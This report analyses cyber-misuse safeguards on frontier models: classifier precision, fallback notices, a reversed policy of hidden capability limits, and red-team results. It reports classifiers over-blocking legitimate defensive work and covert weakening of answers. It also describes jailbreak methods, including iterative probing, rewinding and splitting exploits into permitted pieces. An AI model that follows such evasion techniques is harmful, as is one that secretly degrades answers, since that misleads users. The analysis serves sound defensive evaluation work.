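For Fable 5.1, Anthropic screens requests in two stages. A probe checks all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second AI model, trained as a classifier, then examines that traffic, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. The system's recall and false positive rate are each the product of the two stages' rates. If the probe passed on 99% of harmful requests and the classifier blocked 99% of those, the system's recall would be about 98%. If the probe passed on 10% of legitimate requests and the classifier blocked 5% of those, the system's false positive rate would be 0.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a second stage is attractive, since it removes most of the false positives and lowers recall only slightly.

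Anthropic measured the system's recall on examples of prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses, the categories it wants to block for the general public. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they reached the top of its scale.

A saturated test can still detect a broken safeguard but cannot rank working ones. On a test with 100 harmful examples, a classifier with a true recall of 99.9% would get a perfect score about 90% of the time, and one with a true recall of 99% would do so about 37% of the time, so both would score 100% in roughly a third of comparisons. In use, the worse classifier would miss ten times as many harmful requests. A tester needs thousands of examples, or much harder ones, to distinguish the two reliably.

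Harder examples do show differences. In Anthropic's separate test for finding vulnerabilities, the classifiers should block work on compiled programs and allow work on source code. Sonnet 5's safeguards did not catch every request about compiled programs. On source code, Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive work than Fable 5. It also did slightly better than Opus 5 did at launch, though Anthropic thinks that difference is probably noise.

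Anthropic took the requests for this test from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, and used a language model to grade them. Real traffic makes the test more realistic than invented prompts would, but the sample probably excludes harmful requests that the probes missed, in which case the measured recall is too high. The grader can also make mistakes, and when the classifier makes the same mistake, its answer will be scored as correct.

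Anthropic used a similar method to test how often its models block ordinary defensive work. It sampled cyber-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to select the purely defensive ones, such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, as its wider safety margin would suggest.

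A prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan gives some idea of the size of the change. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working on a user's task. The cyber and biology classifiers triggered in 60% of runs with Fable 5 and 23% with Fable 5.1, including roughly half of the newer model's coding runs. Every run contained a real attack, so these are not false positive rates, but the drop suggests that the newer classifiers are much more selective.

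Blocks have sometimes become more frequent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that when the model returned after the export controls, its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85%. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

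Relative figures like these need to be reported with the starting rate. A 55% cut could take a block rate from 5% to 2.25% or from 1% to 0.45%, and users would notice the first change much more. The figures also need to be reported with recall, because the easiest way to block fewer requests is to let more harmful ones through. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. The evidence for that has to come from recall and deliberate attacks, because the 55% figure doesn't measure the strength of the safeguards.

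Another way to measure over-blocking is to run the same model with and without safeguards on work unrelated to security. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noticed that Anthropic's own results for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, allow this comparison. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but scored 5.1 points lower, and the loss came from cyber safeguards on tasks with no cyber content.

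The loss in score probably understates how often the safeguards triggered, because a weaker model that takes over can still complete some of the tasks. If the weaker model completed half of the reassigned tasks that Fable 5.1 would have completed, a loss of 5.1 points would mean the safeguards had interfered with about 10% of the benchmark's tasks. This kind of test has a great advantage over sampled traffic because nobody has to judge whether a request was legitimate.

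### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very good classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier has 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate. In a million sessions:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,094 |

Only 99 of the 50,094 flags are correct, or about one in 506. The other 99.8% are false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is called precision, and it depends on the base rate, the proportion of sessions that are malicious to begin with:

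precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate prompts, such as the Claude Code test, does not show this effect. The same classifier would have a precision of about 95% on such a set but 0.2% in use, even though its recall and false positive rate would be the same.

Better recall would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, because catching every attacker would add only one correct flag to the 99. Reducing the false positive rate would raise that share much more. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 2% of flags would be correct, and at 0.01%, about half would be. As a rule of thumb, half the flags are correct when the false positive rate is about as low as the base rate of attackers, which is very hard to achieve when attackers are this rare.

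A second screening raises precision because it starts from a group with a higher share of attackers. If another classifier with the same error rates examined the 50,094 flagged sessions, it would flag 98 of the malicious ones and about 2,500 of the legitimate ones, bringing precision to nearly 4%. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they would probably misclassify many of the same requests, such as a student's question about how malware hides, so the gain would be smaller.

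The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but the 5% is close to the rate at which Fable 5's safeguards triggered at launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz notes that the vast majority of requests are not malicious, but he understands why Anthropic put catching attackers first. He thinks the realistic alternative was to withhold Fable 5, and that leaving everyone with Opus 4.8 for every query would be worse than giving it to them for 5% of queries.

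That argument is persuasive when a flag only leads to a somewhat weaker answer. It would not justify closing an account over one flag, since about 505 of every 506 people affected would be innocent. A team of human reviewers also could not read 50,000 conversations to find 99 attackers. An assessment should therefore state the classifier's expected precision at several plausible base rates and what the developer plans to do to the people it flags.

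### Comparing figures between developers

Different companies' published scores aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. A model can complete a request safely by refusing it or by answering only the harmless part. Anthropic's broad test similarly measures the share of responses that don't facilitate the requested harm. Neither is a refusal rate, and a model could improve on both while refusing less often.

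The test prompts also differ. OpenAI's main set consists of difficult conversations, representative of hard cases in real use, in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI adopted this set because models had nearly saturated the earlier tests, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The set is a sensible way to find remaining weaknesses, but it skews comparisons between old and new models. Any newer model will tend to score better than older ones on prompts the older ones handled badly, even if it is no better on average. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all these safety tests. That is encouraging, but it would be more convincing on prompts not selected for the predecessor's mistakes.

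OpenAI also runs these evaluations without its system-level safeguards, so they are closer to Anthropic's Claude Code test than to Anthropic's classifier results. The intended behaviour differs too. OpenAI intends the public version of Astra to refuse requests for proof-of-concept exploits, so a tester who counted those requests as legitimate would give it a lower score for refusing them.

Even scores from one company may not be comparable over time. OpenAI cautions against comparing its latest scores with those in earlier system cards, since its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic reran its older models for the September card, and some of their scores changed because it had updated the tests. Models can be compared safely only if they were tested on the same version of a test under the same conditions. To compare models across companies, an outside body would have to run one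 set of prompts on every model, score the answers against a common rule, and report separately how well each model followed its own developer's rule.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should disclose how a model performs without safeguards and with all of them. Many developers already run cyber tests at both stages but don't necessarily publish both results.

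Results without safeguards show what is at stake if an attacker jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. Results with safeguards give only a lower limit on the harm that someone could do with the released product, because testers never find every way around the protections. Bowen and colleagues describe four combinations:

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
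| **No dangerous capabilities found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Dangerous capabilities found** | May be safe to offer as a restricted online service, with strong protection against theft of the weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

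A developer that published only a high refusal rate could be in either row of the table, but letting people download the weights would be reasonable only in the upper row. The scheme's weakness is that it treats both questions as yes-or-no questions. Mythos 5.1's refusal rate of 90.3% is neither reliable refusal nor frequent compliance, and the table includes no cutoff for classifying it.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that few companies reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Anthropic had published results only for a "low-refusal" version of its models, and Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta had summarized its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and similar weapons in one sentence, and DeepSeek's model card for V3 contained no safety evaluation. Outside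 evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

There are reasonable objections to publishing both. Attackers could use detailed results from tests without safeguards to choose which models to jailbreak or steal, and a list of categories with low recall to decide where to start. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify withholding some details. They propose that companies give the full results to approved government bodies and publish at least whether the model crossed each capability threshold. This seems a fair compromise for capabilities, but it works less well for over-refusal, where there is little to hide and ordinary users have the most interest in the numbers.

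The meaning of "without safeguards" can also be unclear. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so a version without refusals may not exist. Building one costs money and creates an especially attractive target for thieves, but testing without one may give misleading results. Meta tested Llama models for cyber risk "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues note that those models still refused some requests. They suggest that, at minimum, the test version should comply with every request it is capable of fulfilling, which would at least give the term a consistent meaning.

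A more serious worry is that a pair of numbers could reassure people too much. Suppose a model completes 90% of dangerous tasks without safeguards and 1% with them. If the test included no deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, the drop is weak evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. This is a reason to add results from tests that include such attempts, and hardly a reason to publish less.

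A reader can learn a lot by comparing results with and without even one layer of protection, as the broad test in Anthropic's September card shows. Anthropic ran the test once on the bare model and once with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer chat service, with the classifiers off both times.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts: bare model | With system prompt | Over-refusals of benign prompts: bare model | With system prompt |
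|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On harmful prompts, Fable 5.1 is the worst of the four models without the system prompt and practically tied for the best with it. With the system prompt, over-refusals rose only slightly, from none to about one in 300. A company that builds its own product on the bare model should look at the first column of results, and a parent whose child uses claude.ai should look at the second.

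Most of the gap between Fable 5.1's low score and Opus 5's score came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical information to reduce harm. For example, it would decline to name an injection dose but describe how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted many such answers as failures, even when the answers discouraged drug use. The lower score is therefore almost no evidence of how Fable 5.1 handles cyber requests, and an assessment of cyber misuse should report results on those requests separately.

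Anthropic's cyber results do not allow the same comparison, because the company ran the Claude Code prompts without the classifiers and measured the classifiers' recall on other examples. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 59 malicious runs that Mythos 5.1 did not refuse would have got past Fable 5.1's full set of safeguards. If the classifiers caught 99% of harmful requests regardless of how the model responded, fewer than one of the 59 would remain. But a request that looks innocent enough for the model to help with may also be harder for a classifier to detect, in which case many more would get through. Anthropic could settle the question by rerunning the 122 prompts with the classifiers on, which would also show how many of the 61 legitimate requests they block.

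## What happens to a flagged request and what the user is told

Suppose a user asks Fable 5.1 for a working exploit for a flaw in a web server. As the model processes the request, it computes activations, the internal numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). A probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds the results and turns the total into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. A high score sends the exchange to the second-stage classifier. Otherwise, the user gets Fable's answer and never notices the check.

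Anthropic has published the workings of a similar pipeline for another kind of misuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its numbers may differ from those of the cyber safeguards, but it has the same two stages. The probe updates its score at every token, and a moving average keeps one odd word from triggering it. Once the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is

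0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's result is still used at this point because the probe makes somewhat different mistakes from the classifier, and the two work better together than either alone.

Both stages keep checking while the model writes, so a block can come halfway through an answer. Content the user never typed can also trigger one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A defender could therefore ask a harmless question about a folder and be blocked because the folder contains malware.

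### Why two stages cost less than one

The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost of the first stage + share passed on × cost of the second stage

In an earlier version of the pipeline, the first stage was a separate language model that used about a third as much compute as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Together, the two stages used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic (0.33 + 0.10), and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

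A probe removes nearly all of the compute needed for the first check because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When they tried the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the second classifier. The system therefore used about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. It used about a fortieth of the compute of their original single classifier, but some of that saving came from newer classifiers that need less compute.

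The system flagged only 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reached the second stage ended in a block. The first-stage probe can be oversensitive, since its false alarms use extra computing time but users rarely notice them. Its misses are more serious because the second classifier never checks an exchange that the probe lets through. An assessor should therefore ask for the probe's recall separately.

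### How the threshold sets the safety margin

The threshold on the final score determines how many probably harmless requests the system blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of legitimate requests form a bell curve around 0 and those of harmful requests form one around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The last row below shows a better classifier, which moves the harmful scores to around 4.

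| Classifier | Block scores above | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Original, wider margin | 1.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Original, wider still | 0.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| Better | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

As developers widen the margin, they block more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one they catch. The first step catches another 4.4% of harmful requests and blocks another 9.2% of legitimate ones. The second catches another 1.7% and blocks another 15%. A better classifier can miss as few harmful requests as the setting in the second row while blocking far fewer legitimate ones, but developers need time to build it.

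Anthropic didn't want to wait for that before releasing Fable 5's other abilities, so it gave the model a much larger margin than any earlier model had. After the June bypass, Anthropic pointed out that the margin also means someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only tasks that were probably harmless.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, but Anthropic then had more time to refine the classifier. By August, it had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. This update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says this is because the classifier distinguishes better between benign and dual-use questions, but it also says the boundary has moved towards allowing more. According to Anthropic, the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on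 harmful and dual-use research, but an assessor would want to know the measured rate.

### What the user gets instead of an answer

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged exploit request goes to Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 unless the user switches back, which may trigger another switch because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. Flagged requests about biology and frontier AI development now go to Opus 5. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning are not passed to another model.

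Companies that build on Fable through the API, the interface for programs, get a refusal by default and have to opt in to fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal includes a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. It arrives as a successful response, not an error, so a program that checks only for errors could mistake an empty answer for a finished job. The company's own customers learn about the block only if the company tells them.

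Notices can also become less obvious later in a conversation. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send further messages straight to the weaker model to avoid another predictable block. Those answers are still labeled with the model that wrote them, but they don't have the marker included when the model first switched.

Fallback is one of several possible responses, and each has a different mix of costs:

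| Response | What an attacker learns | What a legitimate user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | That this wording triggers the safeguard, and often the category | The whole answer |
| Partial help | Less, because the boundary is harder to see | Some detail, perhaps without knowing it |
| Visible fallback | The same as from a refusal | Some quality |
| Delay for a further check | That something looked suspicious, and later whether it passed | Time |
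| Account action | That recent activity crossed a limit, but not necessarily which request did it | Access, possibly for unrelated work too |

Visible fallback is a good default for a single flag because most flags are false alarms and the user still gets an answer. It does little to discourage probing, in which an attacker tries one wording after another to find what gets through. Anthropic partly addresses this by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction, where Anthropic measures few false positives, but not to cyber. Exempting cyber is fair to defenders, who would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes, but it also lets attackers test cyber wordings for free until they reach the usage limit.

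Delays and account action work better against repeated probing because the developer can base them on a pattern of requests. A person can also review that pattern before the developer suspends anyone.

### How OpenAI and Google handle flagged requests

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors initially rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. When rerouting began, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice of the switch, though API logs named the model that had answered. OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days, but because it turned on rerouting before they were ready, some people could have received a weaker model's work without an on-screen notice.

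With GPT-5.6, OpenAI switched to delaying requests that look risky. The user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks, which are automated. If the answer passes, it continues; otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". The user may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says it won't use this control to switch models without telling the user.

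After many potentially risky requests from an account, OpenAI may temporarily check everything on that account, including requests unrelated to security or biology. This slows probing, but it also slows defenders whose normal work looks suspicious. OpenAI had earlier said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases.

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an API customer whose traffic crosses certain thresholds gets an error with the code "cyber_policy" and may temporarily lose access to the model. If the customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation because of one user.

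Google's research follows the same approach to detection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of a first check that uses little compute to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which quickly rejected most negative examples and saved heavier computation for ambiguous ones. An assessor would still have to ask Google what Gemini users see when a request is flagged and whether another model ever answers it.

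### The limits that Fable 5's users could not see

In its launch post for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor) fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also had a restriction on work to develop frontier AI models, which the post did not list.

Anthropic had disclosed that restriction in the 319-page system card. It covered work such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing AI chips. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable would still answer such requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user could not see. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally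 dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself because, in his view, it let the leading company use its best model for frontier research while holding everyone else back.

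On June 10, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". By June 11, it had revised the system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model, as with cyber and biology requests. API users would receive a reason for each refusal.

The reversal addressed only some of the criticism. Anthropic kept the restriction. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a further reason for it: the company did not want Fable to help foreign adversaries catch up with the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better.

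Anthropic's argument for hiding the limits, which Willison reproduces, is better than the reaction to it might suggest. When a safeguard is visible, an attacker learns after every attempt whether it worked. Someone with 16 versions of a request, ordered from vague to explicit, could start in the middle, halve the range each time, and find the most explicit version that gets through after about four attempts. The developer therefore has to make the safeguard more robust, which takes time and may mean blocking more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it sooner with very few false positives. On this view, secrecy also helps ordinary users, because fewer of them trigger the safeguard.

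But secrecy works least well against the companies it is aimed at, those that train AI models. They can measure whether Fable's code makes training faster and compare its answers with another model's, which ordinary users rarely have the means to do. These tests take longer than reading a notice, so hiding the limits does gain some time.

Secrecy also does harm far beyond the requests affected. At 0.03%, Fable would weaken about 300 answers in a million. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning would have to wonder whether it was one of the 300, and an outside researcher who tested Fable on such tasks couldn't be sure the score reflected its real ability.

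For cyber requests, hidden limits would be worse still. An attacker can run a deliberately weakened exploit and see that it fails, but a defender who gets a deliberately weakened security review may see no problems listed and conclude that the code is safe. A defender who knows that a weaker model did the review can at least get a second opinion.

Later evidence also weakens the case for secrecy. Anthropic warned in June that the visible version might cause more false positives, but by September it counted frontier AI development among the categories with few of them. That could be partly because few people do this work, and Anthropic also had three months to improve the classifier. Still, visibility does not seem to have required a large and lasting increase in false positives.

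### What an assessor should ask

An assessor should first ask whether the developer tells the user about every block. The assessor can easily test visible fallback by sending requests known to trigger the safeguards through each app and API and checking which model answered. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, records which model gave each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. This test would miss hidden limits like those in the June system card, because the model's name would not change. To check for those, the assessor needs a version without the limits for comparison, or at least a written statement from the developer that the product has none.

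The notice should also give a reason. A category such as "cyber" is usually enough for a defender to understand what happened, whereas a list of the words that triggered the block would be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic's category can be empty when a refusal fits none of the named areas, and an assessor should find out how often that happens. In one example for GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised a flagged user to "try rephrasing your request", which could help an honest user who had been unclear but also suggests to an attacker what to try next.

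Users who think a block is wrong need a way to challenge it. Anthropic has a feedback button and refers blocked defenders to its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI accepts complaints through its support team, but a thumbs-down on an answer does not immediately remove account-level checks. Such feedback improves the classifier for later users but does little for the person who was blocked. An assessor should ask how long appeals take and how many succeed. OpenAI's API restrictions have a seven-day period, so an appeal is useful only if it is decided within that time.

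The fallback model also needs an assessment, because it receives the requests that the developer considers most suspicious. Anthropic based its claim that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift on a comparison with Opus 4.8, the model its apps use for flagged cyber requests. But Anthropic's *Fallback credit* also lists Opus 5 as a permitted fallback for Fable 5 and 5.1, so an API customer can choose it instead. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in the Firefox exploit test. Opus 5's own classifiers may well block the same request, but the comparison with Opus 4.8 is no longer enough to show that there is no uplift.

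When Opus 4.8 takes over a flagged request, it may start with work Fable 5 has already done. If Fable is blocked partway through a streamed answer, the API passes the partial text to Opus 4.8, which continues from there. In long tasks, the weaker model could receive much more, since Fable 5's safeguards were slow to flag the ExploitBench sessions. The cyber results in Anthropic's launch post don't measure how much this helps Opus 4.8, because they came from a mode that blocked flagged requests without handing them over. An assessor should let Fable work until it is flagged, have Opus 4.8 finish the task, and compare the result with what Opus 4.8 achieves alone.

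## Testing the safeguards against deliberate attempts to get past them

SC Media reported at the June launch that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when testers made no attempt to evade them. An automated attacker that Anthropic ran against the safeguards succeeded 5.4% of the time. The perfect score shows how the safeguards perform against people who ask once, in plain words, and give up when blocked. A determined attacker changes the request and tries again, and may need to succeed only once.

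In red-teaming, people or programs attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf and report what they find. Anthropic describes the aim as measuring the effort, expertise and number of attempts an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, which the refusal rate on plain requests does not show.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of getting past the safeguards, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

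1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Someone who tries 100 times will probably get past a system that stops 99% of attempts. Making each attempt ten times less likely to work means the attacker needs about ten times as many, which is a serious obstacle for a person typing but a much smaller one for a program.

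Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a request usually brings the same answer, so the formula can overstate the danger of simple repetition. It can also understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each block. It is hard to guess which effect is larger, which is a good reason to test with attackers who adapt.

The formula also assumes the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker would have about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 62%. Closing accounts therefore helps a lot if new accounts are hard to get.

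An attack that takes many steps is harder to complete, unless the attacker can go back to the point just before a block and try again. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 50% chance of getting through, an attacker who has to start over after every block succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. One who can retry the blocked step needs about 20 single-step attempts on average to finish. Whether testers were allowed to go back like this can therefore matter more than how many hours they spent.

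### How testers attacked Fable 5

For most of its red-teaming, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, including exploiting vulnerabilities, building ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if an attacker could not get Fable 5 to complete one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training, so it wouldn't refuse to attack. It could make up to 400 calls per run and could rewind. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their normal safeguards. Since Fable 5 is the most capable of these models, the tenfold drop from Opus 4.8 is strong evidence that the new safeguards made a large difference.

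Each success counted in the 5.4% came at the end of a run of up to 400 calls, so the figure isn't a failure rate per request. It also depends on the tasks, which Anthropic describes as mostly simple, "sometimes as simple as encrypting files on a remote server". At launch, Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Simple tasks look more like ordinary administration, so the rate for serious attacks may well have been lower. But an attacker built on a newer model than Opus 4.7 might do better.

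Anthropic also paid people to attack the safeguards, in two bug bounties run with Gray Swan, and gave access to outside teams. The main results before the June release were:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
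| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one earlier method, and about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
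| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |

The two successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that could also serve defenders. Two in 100,000 is an impressively low rate, but participants couldn't rewind after a block or reach the model through the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They were also attacking a close copy of Fable 5's safeguards on a different model, Opus 4.8, with the same classifier but a probe that Anthropic had to train separately.

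The private bounty tested the right model but produced far fewer attempts. Even if 2,000 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be about 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of getting through at least once. The result rules out an easy way in, but not eventual success by a patient attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute found more in a few hours than the private bounty did in 2,000 submissions. Its testers first got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure how robust the safeguards were, because the testers had to adapt their methods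 to long tasks.

Another outside partner tested the same launch safeguards with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests. The contrast with the institute's results suggests that a fixed list of known attacks is a weak test. Developers can train against known attacks, but a skilled tester looks for attacks they haven't trained against. A fixed list is still useful for checking that old weaknesses haven't returned.

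No developer in this field promises unbreakable safeguards, so an assessor needs to know what result the developer would regard as a pass. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The institute's testing window was too short to confirm this for long tasks, and its testers got past the safeguards on single questions much sooner. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about five days, which fits the expectation better, although it mostly tested the safeguards on Opus 4.8.

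Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the model still has the ability. He thinks they are unlikely to stop attackers with time, resources and motivation. The test results are consistent with his view, but slowing attackers down is very useful if the developer uses that time to detect them.

### Harmless-looking pieces that add up

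For Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised the automated test by removing two tasks and adding seven. It also used a newer model to catch runs that only appeared to succeed, and ran the test eight times for each model. It then retested Fable 5 on the new version and found it and Fable 5.1 comparably robust. The new scores can't be compared with the 5.4% from June because the tasks changed.

Outside teams also tested Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In another 24 scenarios, each with a code file containing a known vulnerability, the same attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's rules allow, but never to produce a working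 exploit.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks in the safeguards, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into pieces that the rules allow. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, and in all four a less capable second model supplied the critical steps. When a request stated the overall goal, the safeguards blocked it.

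Better accuracy on single requests can't solve this problem, because each request was allowed. Even a classifier with perfect recall and no false positives would have let every one of them through. A developer could forbid more of these requests, but they are ordinary defensive and educational work, and forbidding them would mostly burden defenders.

Judging a user's requests together is more promising than judging each one alone. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about one in 5,000, so blocking it would be hard to justify. If the requests were independent evidence, ten of them would raise the chance to about 9%, and fifteen to about 77%.

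These numbers are too optimistic, because a defender working on one vulnerability also sends many related requests. They still show how a pattern of requests can be informative even when no single request is. 10a Labs found something similar in June: the classifiers reacted to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together. But a classifier can combine only the requests it receives. OpenAI warns that a user can spread permitted steps over several sessions, accounts, products and tools, so it assesses cyber risk for whole operations and campaigns.

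The developer also has to decide how much such a result matters. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. This is plausible for well-documented vulnerabilities, and the developer could test it by having the same testers attempt the four tasks with only the weaker model and the same amount of time. If they failed or took much longer, Fable 5.1 would have given them real uplift even though it never broke a rule.

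### Tests of OpenAI's models

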